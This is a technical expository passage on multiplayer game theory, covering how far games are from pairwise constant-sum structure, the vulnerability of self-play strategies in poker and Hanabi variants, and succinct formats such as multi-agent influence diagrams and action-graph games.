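The largest error is 2, so δ = 2. Most of this distance comes from the constant-sum condition rather than from pairwise structure. The owners' total payoff ranges from −3 to 6 in the original game, but in a constant-sum game it must be the same in every outcome. Without that condition, a polymatrix game can come within 0.25 by giving an open owner a payoff of 5.75, 2.25 or −1.25, depending on the number of competitors.

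Li and Huang prove that half the range of the total payoff is at most *n*δ. For the cafés this gives 4.5 ≤ 3δ, or δ ≥ 1.5. Even a two-player game, which is pairwise by definition, has a positive δ if its total payoff varies. A large δ can therefore mean that the players' interactions don't split into pairs, that the players can gain or lose together, or both, and only the first matters for description size.

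### Finding the distance

A linear program finds δ and the nearest game together. Its unknowns are δ, the edge payoffs *v*ᵢⱼ and a constant *c*ᵢⱼ for each pair. The program minimises δ subject to

−δ ≤ *u*ᵢ(*a*) − Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) ≤ δ for every player *i* and every combination of strategies *a*,

*v*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) + *v*ⱼᵢ(*a*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ) = *c*ᵢⱼ for every pair and every combination of their strategies.

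The first condition limits the error, and the second makes every edge game constant-sum.

With 20 players and two actions each, the program has only 1,711 unknowns, but the first condition consists of about 42 million inequalities, two for each entry of the full payoff table. Checking how well a short description fits therefore requires going through the full table, whose size grows exponentially with the number of players. In one set of experiments, Li and Huang compute δ exactly only for games with at most 60,000 strategy combinations. A one-shot game with two actions per player exceeds this limit at 16 players.

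For larger games, they keep only some of the strategies. This removes inequalities, so the minimum cannot rise, and the result is a lower bound on δ.

### A lower bound from four payoffs

A single mixed difference also gives a lower bound on the error of any pairwise fit. In any polymatrix game, the mixed difference is zero. If a polymatrix game matches a player's payoff to within δ, each of the four payoffs in the mixed difference is off by at most δ, so the original mixed difference is at most 4δ. The error of every pairwise fit is therefore at least a quarter of the largest mixed difference, whether or not the fitted game is constant-sum.

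In the café game, the mixed difference of 1 gives an error of at least 0.25, which the polymatrix fit above attains.

Li and Huang apply this bound to three-player Kuhn poker. They fix a strategy for the third player and let each of the other two switch between two strategies. The third player's expected payoffs are 2, −1.0833, −0.6667 and 0.25, and the mixed difference is 2 + 1.0833 + 0.6667 + 0.25 = 4. The distance is therefore at least 1, in a game where nobody can win more than 4 chips. These four payoffs are enough to establish this, although the strategy table has 281 trillion rows.

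They find similar distances for three-player Goofspiel, in which players bid for a series of prizes. The highest bid wins each prize, and tied bids win nothing. When players cannot see each other's bids, δ is 2.5 with three prizes and 4.625 with four, about half the largest payoff in both cases.

### A poker game with an adjustable shared pot

Li and Huang construct a family of three-player games called *pairpot* to study games at a known distance. Each player is independently dealt a high or a low card with equal probability, then checks or bets without seeing what the others do. A public signal can reverse the order of the cards, so "high" means high after any reversal. A strategy specifies whether to check or bet for each pairing of card and signal, so each player has 16 strategies and the three players have 4,096 strategy combinations.

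In the basic game, each pair of players settles a separate side pot:

- If both bet, the player with the higher card receives 1 from the other, and a tie pays nothing.
- If only one bets, that player receives 1/2 from the other.
- If both check, nobody pays.

This is a constant-sum polymatrix game, so its distance is 0. Li and Huang then add a shared pot multiplied by a factor λ. If at least two players bet and one holds a higher card than all the other bettors, that player collects λ/2 from each of them.

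The distance is proportional to λ. This follows from the paper's linearity lemma. Adding two constant-sum polymatrix games, or multiplying one by a number, produces another. Subtracting the side pots from both the game and its fit changes none of the errors, so the distance depends only on the shared pot. Multiplying the shared pot by λ multiplies the smallest possible error by λ.

Leaving the shared pot out of the fit gives an upper bound on the distance, equal to the largest amount that anyone can expect to win or lose in the pot. Suppose λ = 1 and a player bets only with a high card against two opponents who bet only with low ones. With probability 1/8, the player has a high card and both opponents have low ones, so the player wins 1. With probability 2/8, the player and exactly one opponent have high cards, so the player wins 1/2 from the other opponent. The expected win is 1/8 + 1/8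 = 1/4, and Li and Huang prove that no strategies give more, so δ ≤ λ/4.

The linear program finds a better fit, with δ = λ/16. Li and Huang leave open how to derive this value by hand, but a mixed difference proves that it cannot be lower. Suppose λ = 1 and one player always bets, while each opponent bets either only with low cards or only with high ones. The first player's expected payoffs from the shared pot are:

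| | Second opponent bets low cards | Second opponent bets high cards |
|---|---|---|
| First opponent bets low cards | 1/4 | −1/16 |
| First opponent bets high cards | −1/16 | −1/8 |

The mixed difference is −1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 1/4, and a quarter of this is 1/16.

A game with a shared pot can still split into pairwise games. In an earlier version, the shared pot depended only on the cards and not on who had bet, and the distance was 0 for every λ. The effect of a third player's card can be averaged into each edge game because the card is a chance event, but the effect of a third player's decision can't be averaged in this way.

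Li and Huang relate δ to their guarantee about revising a strategy during play. The guarantee does not depend on δ, but one of its terms covers changes in the players' total payoff, and that term is at most 2*n*δ. This bound can be very loose. In three-player Kuhn poker, the total payoff never changes, so the term is zero, but the bound is at least 6, which is more than any player can win.

### How a strategy fares against new opponents

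MacQueen and Wright introduced δ to study *self-play*, in which a learning algorithm improves by playing against copies of itself. The resulting strategy may do badly against players who learned separately. MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's *vulnerability* as the amount by which its payoff can fall when the other players independently switch away from the strategies it trained against.

In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is not vulnerable. The opponent can only reduce the player's payoff by gaining the same amount, and at an equilibrium the opponent can't gain by changing strategy. With three players, an equilibrium strategy can be vulnerable even if the game splits perfectly into constant-sum pairs.

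One example is the game Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each choose to attack player 0 or the other attacker. Attacking player 0 wins *β* from player 0 unless player 0 defends. If player 1 attacks player 0 while player 2 attacks player 1, player 2 wins *β* from player 1, and the same holds with the roles reversed. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel.

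The game has an equilibrium in which player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everyone gets 0, and if player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, player 1 would win *β* from player 0 but lose *β* to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0, player 0 loses 2*β*.

The equilibrium of the whole game is not an equilibrium of the edge games. In the edge game with player 0, player 1 would gain *β* by attacking. MacQueen and Wright call a combination of strategies *γ-subgame stable* if no player can gain more than γ in any single edge game by switching strategy. In Offense-Defense, γ = *β*.

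If the strategies are γ-subgame stable in a constant-sum polymatrix game within δ of the original, a player's vulnerability is at most

(*n* − 1)γ + 2δ.

The first term comes from the edge games. A player has at most *n* − 1 opponents, and each can gain at most γ in its edge game with the player. Since that game is constant-sum, the player loses at most γ there. The second term covers the error of the fit, which can overstate or understate the player's payoff by up to δ both before and after the opponents switch. In Offense-Defense, the bound is 2*β* + 0, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

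Applying the bound to self-play in general also requires knowing which strategies the learning produces. Many algorithms minimise *regret*, the amount a player would have gained by using the best fixed strategy throughout. With several players, the players' choices can remain correlated because they have adjusted to the same history of play. That correlation disappears when a player faces opponents it did not train with. MacQueen and Wright prove that the effect of this loss is limited in games near constant-sum polymatrix games. Once such an algorithm has converged, the players' separate strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which no player can gain more than 2(*n* + 1)δ by switching.

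*Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a step towards explaining why regret-minimising algorithms often come close to a Nash equilibrium in games where no theorem guarantees it.

### Fitting only the strategies in use

For many games, the bound is useless if δ has to cover every strategy, including absurd ones. MacQueen and Wright therefore also define δ and γ for a limited set of strategies, such as those an algorithm learns in self-play. The bound still holds if the opponents choose from that set. As Bad Card illustrates, a game may be much closer to pairwise once players avoid obviously bad moves.

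Their algorithm *SGDecompose* searches for a suitable pairwise game. It combines strategies from several training runs into every possible *match-up*, such as the first player's strategy from one run, the second player's from another and the third player's from yet another. All edge payoffs start at zero. In each round, the algorithm computes the best reply to every strategy in every edge game, then adjusts the edge payoffs in small steps to reduce two errors, the difference from the original payoffs and the gains from switching to the best replies. It reports the largest remaining errors as δ and γ.

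SGDecompose was tested on a three-player version of Leduc poker with eight cards, one private card per player, one public card and two rounds of betting. The strategies came from CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm for game trees, run from 900 random starting points. The results were divided into 30 sets of 30, and SGDecompose was run once on each set.

| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
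| δ | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| γ | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Bound divided by measured vulnerability | 1.89 | 2.51 | 3.05 |

With the average values, the bound is 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026. The measured vulnerability was around 0.01, but this figure covers only opponents who use other CFR+ strategies from the same set. A player who tried to exploit these strategies might do more damage.

The fit was close even though a polymatrix game has far fewer adjustable numbers than there were payoffs to match. Each set has 30³ = 27,000 match-ups with three payoffs each, or 81,000 payoffs in total. With 30 strategies per player, a constant-sum polymatrix game is described by 900 payoffs to one player in each of its three edge games, plus three constants. These 2,703 numbers reproduced all 81,000 payoffs to within about 0.01.

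But some of the closeness may come from the similarity of the strategies. Suppose Ann opens her café, and Bob and Cal each raise their probability of opening from 0.5 to 0.6. The mixed difference in her payoff is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, compared with 1 when they switch from shut to open. Any game looks more pairwise when players make only small changes. MacQueen and Wright compared the probabilities of reaching each leaf of the Leduc tree under different strategy combinations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The largest difference within a set averaged 0.22. The set with the most varied strategies, at 0.26, also had the highest vulnerability.

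They conjecture that multiplayer Texas Hold'em is similar, and that good players stay in a part of the game that is nearly pairwise, but the full game is too large for them to check this directly.

For contrast, they used a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Chance deals hand A or B, and only the first player sees it. The first player sends one of two signals, and the other two each choose *a* or *b*. Everyone gets 1 if both choices match the hand and 0 otherwise. Across 30 training runs, some groups learned to use the first signal for A and others for B. When players from different groups met, their payoff could fall from 1 to 0, so the vulnerability was about 1.

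SGDecompose found δ = 0.5 and γ close to 0, which gives a bound of 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. However, the fitted game is perfectly stable only because it gives every player a payoff of 0.5 whatever they do.

The value of δ also does not prove that this game is far from pairwise. The players' total payoff ranges from 0 to 3, and half that range divided among three players is 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5. A two-player version would have the same distance for the same reason. The mixed difference is better evidence. If the first player signals truthfully and the other two both switch from misreading the signals to reading them correctly, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so every polymatrix fit, constant-sum or not, has an error of at least 0.25.

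### Closeness and description size

If δ is small for all strategies and the edge games are small, the edge games give a short approximate description of the original game. Any Nash equilibrium of the pairwise game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. At such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than 2δ in the original game by switching strategies, because the player's payoffs before and after the switch each differ by at most δ between the two games.

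An exact description may still be as long as before. Suppose we start with a constant-sum polymatrix game with 20 players and two actions each, and randomly raise or lower each entry in its full payoff table by 0.01. The new game has a distance of at most 0.01, but by the earlier counting argument, recording whether each entry went up or down takes about 2.6 megabytes for almost every set of random changes.

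A game can also be far from pairwise and have a short description. In the simultaneous passing game, δ is 0.5 for any number of players, as in the Hanabi example, yet the rule fits in one sentence.

The Leduc result is weaker than closeness for all strategies, because it applies only to match-ups between learned strategies. The fitted edge games predict how CFR+ players will do against one another, but the error could be much larger when one player bets on every hand. The fit also did not save space, because SGDecompose stores it as a poly-EFG, which is no smaller than the original tree, and MacQueen and Wright needed the full tree to train the strategies.

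## Short descriptions of sequential games that do not split into pairs

A game tree repeats the same payoffs many times when a player's payoff depends on only a few of the moves. If Ann's takings depend only on the weather, Bob's choice and her own, a tree that also includes 18 other café owners lists the same eight amounts across about two million leaves. Several other formats record each dependence once. They do not require payoffs to be sums over pairs, so they also cover many games that fail the mixed-difference test.

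### Multi-agent influence diagrams

A *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, stands for a game tree without listing it. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended a format that Howard and Matheson had developed in 1984 for a single decision maker, and Koller and Milch (2003) published a journal version under the same title. A MAID is a directed graph without cycles. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its *parents*. There are three kinds of variable:

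- A *chance variable* has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.
- A *decision variable* belongs to a player. Its parents are the things the player knows when choosing, and it has no table.
- A *payoff variable* also belongs to a player, and its table has one number for every combination of its parents' values. A player's total payoff is the sum of their payoff variables.

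Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) use a small hiring game as an illustration in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. A worker is naturally hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. The company sees only whether the worker went, then decides whether to offer a job. The company cares about the worker's temperament but not about the degree.

| Variable | Kind | Parents | Numbers in table |
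|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | chance | none | 2 |
| University | worker's decision | temperament | none |
| Job offer | company's decision | university | none |
| Worker's payoff | payoff | temperament, university, job offer | 8 |
| Company's payoff | payoff | temperament, job offer | 4 |

The tree for this game has eight leaves and 16 payoffs, while the MAID has 12 payoffs. The company's table is shorter because it leaves out the degree.

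To turn a MAID into a tree, one orders the variables so that parents come first, then branches on each decision and each chance variable that somebody observes. Two positions for the same decision are in the same information set if the decision's parents have the same values at both. Here the company has two information sets, one where the worker went to university and one where the worker did not.

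Suppose a MAID has *c* chance variables and *p* payoff variables, and no variable has more than *m* values or *k* parents. Its tables then contain at most

*c* · *m*ᵏ⁺¹ + *p* · *m*ᵏ

numbers. If it also has *d* decisions, all the variables have *m* values and players observe all the chance variables, the tree has *m*ᶜ⁺ᵈ leaves. The tree grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the MAID only with the number of parents. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, point out that the tables can still be exponentially large if the number of parents grows with the diagram, and that researchers therefore usually assume a low maximum.

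### A road with twenty owners

Koller and Milch's main example is a sequential version of the road game from the section on one-shot games. The owners now choose from north to south, as the road reaches their plots, and each has private information about what their land is suitable for. They can see only what stands immediately to the north on both sides of the road, and they don't know what the owner across the road is choosing.

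The parents of an owner's payoff variable are the owner's building and information and the three neighbouring buildings. Every variable has three possible values, so the payoff table has 3⁵ = 243 entries. With 20 owners, ten on each side of the road, the four at the ends have one neighbour fewer, so their tables have 81 entries each. The MAID therefore has 16 × 243 + 4 × 81 = 4,212 payoffs, plus 60 probabilities for the private information. The tree branches on 20 chance variables and 20 decisions, so it has 3⁴⁰ leaves, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Adding one plot on each side adds 492 numbers to the MAID and makes the tree 81 times as large.

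The payoff tables can combine the neighbours' choices in any way. For example, a mall might make money only if there are homes both to the north and to the south. The game then doesn't split into pairs, but its description is the same length.

### Short games with long strategies

The description has no table for a decision variable because the player chooses the probabilities. A strategy assigns a probability to each action for every combination of the parents' values, and these combinations are the player's information sets in the tree. Strategies are therefore equally large in both formats, as Blum and colleagues note, even when the MAID is much smaller than the tree.

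In the road game, strategies also have short descriptions. An owner has at most three parents, so at most 27 information sets and 81 probabilities. But suppose 20 café owners paint their signs red or blue in turn, and each sees all the earlier signs. An owner earns 1 for matching the next owner to paint, and the last owner earns 1 for matching the first. Each payoff depends on two colours, so 80 numbers describe all the payoffs. Yet the last owner has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 information sets, and all the owners together have 1,048,575.

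In this game a short strategy happens to be good enough. The last owner can copy the first, which makes it best for the nineteenth to copy the first too, and so on back to the second. But a general list of strategies still needs an entry for every information set.

The same problem arises when one player moves many times. In a MAID with perfect recall, each of a player's decisions and all its parents are also parents of that player's later decisions. In a two-stage road game by Blum and colleagues, an owner first plans a house or a store, then receives an unreliable report of a neighbour's plan, and finally builds. The owner's last decision has two parents, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 full sequences of plan, report and building. If the project had ten stages, with a new report before each later decision, there would be 2 · 4⁹ = 524,288 sequences. The game's description would grow by only a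 few small tables per stage, provided each payoff depended on only a few variables.

Letting players forget makes their strategies shorter, but it can remove the equilibrium. Fox and colleagues describe a game in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it later, and he loses if the two are inconsistent. If he cannot remember what he submitted and randomises separately each time, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Randomising once, over complete plans, restores an equilibrium, but the list of plans can be enormous.

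The size of the game and the size of a strategy can therefore vary independently:

| | Short strategies | Long strategies |
|---|---|---|
| **Short game** | road game | sign painting with all earlier signs visible |
| **Long game** | 20 players choosing once, blindly, with patternless payoffs | the same payoffs, with players moving in turn and seeing everything |

*Multilinear Games* (Chan, Jiang and colleagues) studies cases where a player has a huge number of complete strategies but can still describe a randomised one briefly. For example, a guard who can protect five of 20 buildings has 15,504 ways to choose them, but 20 probabilities are enough if expected payoffs depend only on how likely each building is to be protected. Like the sequence form, this shorter description does not reduce the growth that comes from the number of players. With 20 such players, a general payoff array would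 still have 20²⁰ entries per player.

A short strategy can sometimes approximate a long one. Schwarz and colleagues study games in which actions are randomly unavailable and players see which ones are available before they choose. With two actions per decision, each chosen action was either the only one available or one of two, so a sequence of ten choices has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Schwarz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a list with one number per sequence of the original game can approximately reproduce any equilibrium strategy.

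### When play can end early

Every path through a MAID's tree contains the same decisions, which is wasteful if play often stops early. Koller and Milch warn that a naive MAID can then be exponentially larger than the tree. The tree for the sequential passing game with 20 players has 420 payoffs. If each player's payoff variable has all 20 decisions as parents, the MAID has 20 tables with 1,048,576 entries each.

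Extra variables solve this problem. After the second player's move, one can add a chance variable that records whether the first two players have both passed. After each later move, another chance variable combines the previous record with the newest decision. These variables are not random, since their parents determine their values. Each of the 19 records has two values and two parents, so its table has eight entries. Each player's payoff depends only on the last record and needs two entries. The whole description has 19 × 8 + 20 × 2 = 192 numbers.

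The simultaneous version takes the same 192 numbers to describe, since it differs only in what the players observe. The hypergraphical format, which adds up payoffs over small groups, requires the full table of 20,971,520 numbers for that version.

Hammond and colleagues state that any game tree can be converted into a MAID of at most the same size. But finding a good conversion takes some care, and a poor one can also make strategies longer. *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games*, by Miroslav Dudík and Geoffrey Gordon, gives the example of Indian poker, in which each player holds a card against their forehead and sees everyone's card but their own. The betting follows three-player Kuhn poker, with at most five decisions.

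A natural MAID has five decisions on every path, each with all the earlier ones as parents. This gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 betting situations, although only 12 can occur in the real game. The MAID also includes deals in which two players hold the same card. With eight cards, its strategies need 62 × 8² = 3,968 numbers, compared with 24 × 8 × 7 = 1,344 for only the situations that can arise.

### Counting players instead of naming them

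A payoff can depend on every player and still have a short table if only the number of players choosing each action matters. Suppose 20 neighbours each decide whether to pay 1 towards repairing a shared road. If at least 12 pay, the repair goes ahead and is worth 3 to each neighbour, including those who did not pay.

| | Enough others pay | Too few others pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 (11 or more others) | −1 (10 or fewer) |
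| Don't pay | 3 (12 or more others) | 0 (11 or fewer) |

Even without this pattern, a symmetric game with 20 players and two actions would need only 40 numbers, because a player can choose either action while anywhere from 0 to 19 others pay. The full table and the full tree each have 20,971,520 numbers. With *n* players, the symmetric game would need 2*n* numbers.

This game is not pairwise. In a symmetric game, the mixed difference compares the payoffs when *k*, *k* + 1 and *k* + 2 others pay:

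*f*(*k* + 2) − 2*f*(*k* + 1) + *f*(*k*).

It is zero for every *k* only if each additional contributor changes the payoff by the same amount. With *k* = 9, it is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for a neighbour who pays and 0 for one who doesn't. Because this value depends on the player's own action, the game isn't even strategically equivalent to one that splits into pairs. Every player affects every other and no sum over pairs reproduces the payoffs, yet the description grows only linearly.

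In an *anonymous* game, head counts are still all that matters, but players may have different payoff tables. One neighbour might value the repair at 5 and another at 2. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, give the number of payoffs per player as

*m* · C(*n* + *m* − 2, *m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of actions and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The second factor counts the ways in which the other *n* − 1 players can divide themselves among the actions. Five players with three actions need 45 payoffs each instead of 243.

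If the number of actions is fixed, this is polynomial in *n*, but it grows quickly with the number of actions. With 20 players, each player's table has 40 entries if there are two actions, 630 if there are three and about 69 million if there are ten.

*Action-graph games* keep the payoff tables small when there are many actions. Their graph has a node for each action instead of each player. A player's payoff depends only on the action they choose and on how many players choose each of its neighbours, which may include the action itself. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat prove in *Action-Graph Games* that a game with *n* players and *A* actions, each with at most *I* neighbours, can be described with at most *A* · C(*n* − 1 + *I*, *I*) payoffs. For a fixed *I*, this bound is polynomial in *n*.

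In one example, players may open a coffee shop on any block of a rectangular grid or stay out of the market. An owner's payoff depends on the numbers of shops on the same block, on the surrounding blocks and elsewhere. With 20 players and a grid of five by six blocks, the full table has about 10³¹ payoffs. An action graph that connects every block to every other needs about 5.7 × 10¹⁴, because it keeps a separate count for each of the 30 blocks.

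Jiang and colleagues therefore add *function nodes*, which compute a value from other nodes and cannot hold tokens. For each block, one function node can count the shops on the surrounding blocks and another can count the shops elsewhere. An owner's payoff then depends on three counts, and the description needs 30 × C(22, 3) = 46,200 numbers, plus the payoff for staying out.

Function nodes can also represent payoffs that are sums, though not necessarily over pairs of players. In a *congestion game*, each action uses a set of resources, such as the road segments on a route, and a player's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each resource used, that depend on how many players use that resource. For 20 drivers and 30 segments, the description consists of 600 numbers for the delays, plus a list of the segments in each available route. A driver's total delay is a sum over segments, but it need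 not split into a sum over pairs of drivers, because the eleventh car on a segment may add far more delay than the tenth.

Action-graph games can represent any one-shot game. If no two players share an action and every action is a neighbour of all the other players' actions, the representation has as many payoffs as the full payoff table.

### Counts that build up over time

*Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2012) extends the format to sequential games. At each time step, the players who move place their tokens simultaneously, and the counts accumulate across steps. Players may observe some of the current counts, earlier decisions or chance events before they move.

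In the main example, 20 cars approach a tollbooth with three lanes, in four waves of five. The drivers in a wave see how many cars have already chosen each lane, then pick their lanes simultaneously. A driver's payoff falls as more cars choose the same lane earlier or at the same time.

A driver in the first wave can share a lane with up to four others, so the count is between 1 and 5. The upper limit is 10 in the second wave, 15 in the third and 20 in the fourth. The description therefore needs 3 × (5 + 10 + 15 + 20) = 150 payoffs, while the tree has 3²⁰ leaves, or about 3.5 billion.

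Strategies are also short, because drivers see only how many cars took each lane. The 15 cars ahead of the last wave can split among three lanes in 136 ways, so a driver in that wave has 136 information sets. A driver who saw which lane each car took would have 3¹⁵, or more than 14 million.

The tollbooth game does not split into pairs, even if every extra car in a lane causes the same delay. As in the game with the painted signs, observation links the players, because a driver in the second wave may respond to a first-wave driver's choice of lane, and that response affects the other second-wave drivers.

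A direct MAID for this game is exponentially large, because the payoff of a driver in the last wave depends on all 20 decisions, either directly or through variables that each count over many parents at once. Jiang and colleagues shorten it the same way the passing game can be shortened, by adding variables that update each lane's count one car at a time. The size of the resulting MAID is polynomial in the size of the temporal action-graph game.

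### Rules, programs and circuits

The rules of a card game are shorter than any of these graphs. Dudík and Gordon use this fact by defining a *succinct extensive-form game* as anything that can answer certain questions about a tree, such as a computer program. The questions are:

- Where does play start?
- Which information set does a given position belong to, or is it a leaf?
- Who moves at that information set, and how many actions are there?
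- Which position follows a given action?
- What are the probabilities at a chance move?
- What are the payoffs at a given leaf?

The program must also supply upper bounds on the total size of the players' strategies and on how much a player could gain by deviating. A MAID can provide all of this information, so it is a special case.

A short program can answer queries about six-player Kuhn poker without storing any of the game's 972,720 leaves. Strategies for all six players take 6 × 448 = 2,688 numbers, one for each action at each information set. Shortening the program does not reduce this count, so a game with a one-page program can still have strategies too long to write down.

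Someone who can only query individual payoffs can't directly see patterns in them. Suppose 20 players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone receives 1 at a single secret combination and 0 otherwise. Finding the combination can take 1,048,575 queries. Even half a million answers of 0 wouldn't settle whether the game splits into pairs, because it does if all payoffs are 0 but not if there is a secret combination.

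Expected payoffs are also a problem, because calculating them exactly may require visiting every leaf. Dudík and Gordon therefore simulate random plays and average the results. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the standard error after 10,000 independent plays is at most 0.005, however many players there are. Rare, large payoffs are harder to detect. If the secret combination gave each player 1,048,576 and everyone chose at random, it would add 1 to each player's expected payoff, but 10,000 plays would miss it 99 per cent of the time. This is why the bound on possible gains matters. Their algorithm finds only an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends moves during play, and it has a small chance of failure.

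A circuit that computes the payoffs reveals more than a program that only answers queries, because one can inspect its parts. In the game with the secret combination, a simple circuit compares each choice with a stored digit, so one can read off the combination, although a more complicated circuit could hide it.

MAIDs can simulate circuits. Each logical operation on two inputs becomes a chance variable with two parents that determine its value, and each binary digit of a payoff becomes a payoff variable with one parent. The records in the passing game are a circuit of this kind. A one-shot game whose payoffs can be computed by a small circuit therefore has a short MAID in which no chance or payoff variable has more than two parents.

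Short descriptions aren't always useful. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat remark that one could give interesting games short ID numbers. Anyone with the catalogue could look up a game by its number, but an algorithm can't compute anything about the game from the number alone.

### The formats compared

| Format | Structure it exploits | What its size can be exponential in | Pairwise structure needed? |
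|---|---|---|---|
| Game tree | play that ends early or involves few players on each path | moves on a path | no |
| Network extensive-form game | payoffs and observations that split into pairs | moves on a path in one edge game | yes |
| MAID | variables that depend directly on few others | parents of a chance or payoff variable | no |
| Anonymous payoff table | payoffs that depend only on head counts | actions per player | no |
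| Action-graph game | payoffs that depend on head counts at a few actions | neighbours of an action or function node | no |
| Temporal action-graph game | the same, with moves over time | parents of a chance variable or payoff function | no |
| Program or circuit | any rule that a short calculation can express | players, if the payoffs follow no such rule | no |

These formats overlap considerably. Jiang and colleagues prove that any MAID has a temporal action-graph game of the same size, and Hammond and colleagues' conversion turns any tree into a MAID that is no larger. This conversion applies to the tree of a network extensive-form game that starts by picking an edge at random, so pairwise games with small edge games also have short MAIDs.

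## What a short description makes easier to compute

A short description helps only if algorithms can use it directly, without first expanding 1,520 numbers into a table of 21 million. Researchers usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of its input, so a shorter format can make the same task look harder. For example, one can find every equilibrium in which nobody randomises by checking each combination of strategies. This is efficient when the input is the full payoff table, because the table has a row for every combination. When the input is a short pairwise description, the same check takes time exponential in the input's length.

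### Expected payoffs and best responses

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' current strategies. It is easy to find in pairwise games because the player's expected payoff against each opponent can be computed separately.

In the version of the café game that splits into pairs, an owner who opens gets −1 from each competitor who opens and 3 from each who stays shut. Suppose Bob opens with probability 0.5 and Cal with probability 0.8. If Ann opens, she expects 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1 from the game with Bob and 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 from the game with Cal. Her expected total is 0.8, and staying shut gives 0, so opening is her best response.

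With 20 players and two actions each, computing a player's expected payoff from one action takes 38 products when payoffs are sums of pairwise terms. A general payoff table has 524,288 combinations of opponents' choices for each action.

In a network of game trees, the same addition gives a value for each of a player's move sequences. Suppose Ann moves first in two matches of Kuhn poker and cannot tell Bob from Cal. She has a Queen, checks, and faces a bet. Both opponents always bet with a King, but Bob bluffs with a Jack half the time and Cal only one time in ten. Including the probability of the deal, her two options are worth:

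| | Against Bob | Against Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then call | −0.167 | −0.300 | −0.467 |
| Check, then fold | −0.250 | −0.183 | −0.433 |

Ann should fold in both matches, although she would call against Bob if she could recognise him. Working backwards, she includes the better total, −0.433, in the value of checking, which she then compares with the value of betting. The calculation visits each leaf of her matches once.

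Piliouras and colleagues find best responses with a *linear program*, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. They describe the method for two players, but it extends to more neighbours, which only add terms to the sum.

### When a short description is not enough

Suppose many players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone receives 1 if their choices satisfy a list of conditions such as "player 3 chooses 1, or player 8 chooses 0, or player 9 chooses 1". The list can be short, and checking one combination of choices is quick. But if each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is the fraction of all combinations that satisfy the list. For long lists, nobody knows an efficient way to count the satisfying combinations, or even to decide whether any exist.

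In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends actions and no player gains by disobeying. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method for finding one needs a short description of the game and an efficient way to compute expected payoffs when the players randomise independently. If a game has both, and the number of actions is not too large, the method runs in polynomial time.

Polymatrix games meet this condition, but so do many games that don't split into pairs. In the simultaneous passing game, a player's expected payoff is the probability that everyone passes. If 20 players each pass with probability 0.9, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

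Finding the best correlated equilibrium is much harder than finding just one. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* considers a slightly weaker concept, in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Even for this concept, finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in polymatrix games.

Being able to look up individual payoffs is also not enough to find Nash equilibria efficiently. Rubinstein proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm limited to such access needs a number of lookups exponential in the number of players to find even an approximate equilibrium.

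### Zero-sum pairwise games

Nash equilibria are easy to compute in a polymatrix game if all the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved this in 2009 for networks in which every edge game is zero-sum. *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2016) gave a linear program that works even when only the overall total is zero.

The unknowns are the probability *x*ⱼ(*b*) with which each player *j* chooses each action *b*, and a number *w*ᵢ for each player *i*. The program minimises Σᵢ *w*ᵢ subject to

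*w*ᵢ ≥ Σⱼ Σ_b *u*ᵢⱼ(*a*, *b*) · *x*ⱼ(*b*) for every player *i* and every action *a* of that player.

The right side is player *i*'s expected payoff from action *a*, so *w*ᵢ is at least *i*'s best-response payoff, and therefore at least *i*'s actual payoff. Since the actual payoffs add up to zero, Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cannot be negative. At a Nash equilibrium every player gets the best-response payoff, so the sum can be zero, and Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Conversely, if the sum is zero, every *w*ᵢ must equal the player's actual payoff. Nobody can then gain by deviating, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

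The proof uses both the pairwise structure and the zero-sum condition. The pairwise structure makes the right side linear, whereas a three-player interaction would multiply two opponents' probabilities. The zero-sum condition removes the players' actual payoffs from the problem. Those payoffs contain products of probabilities even in a pairwise game.

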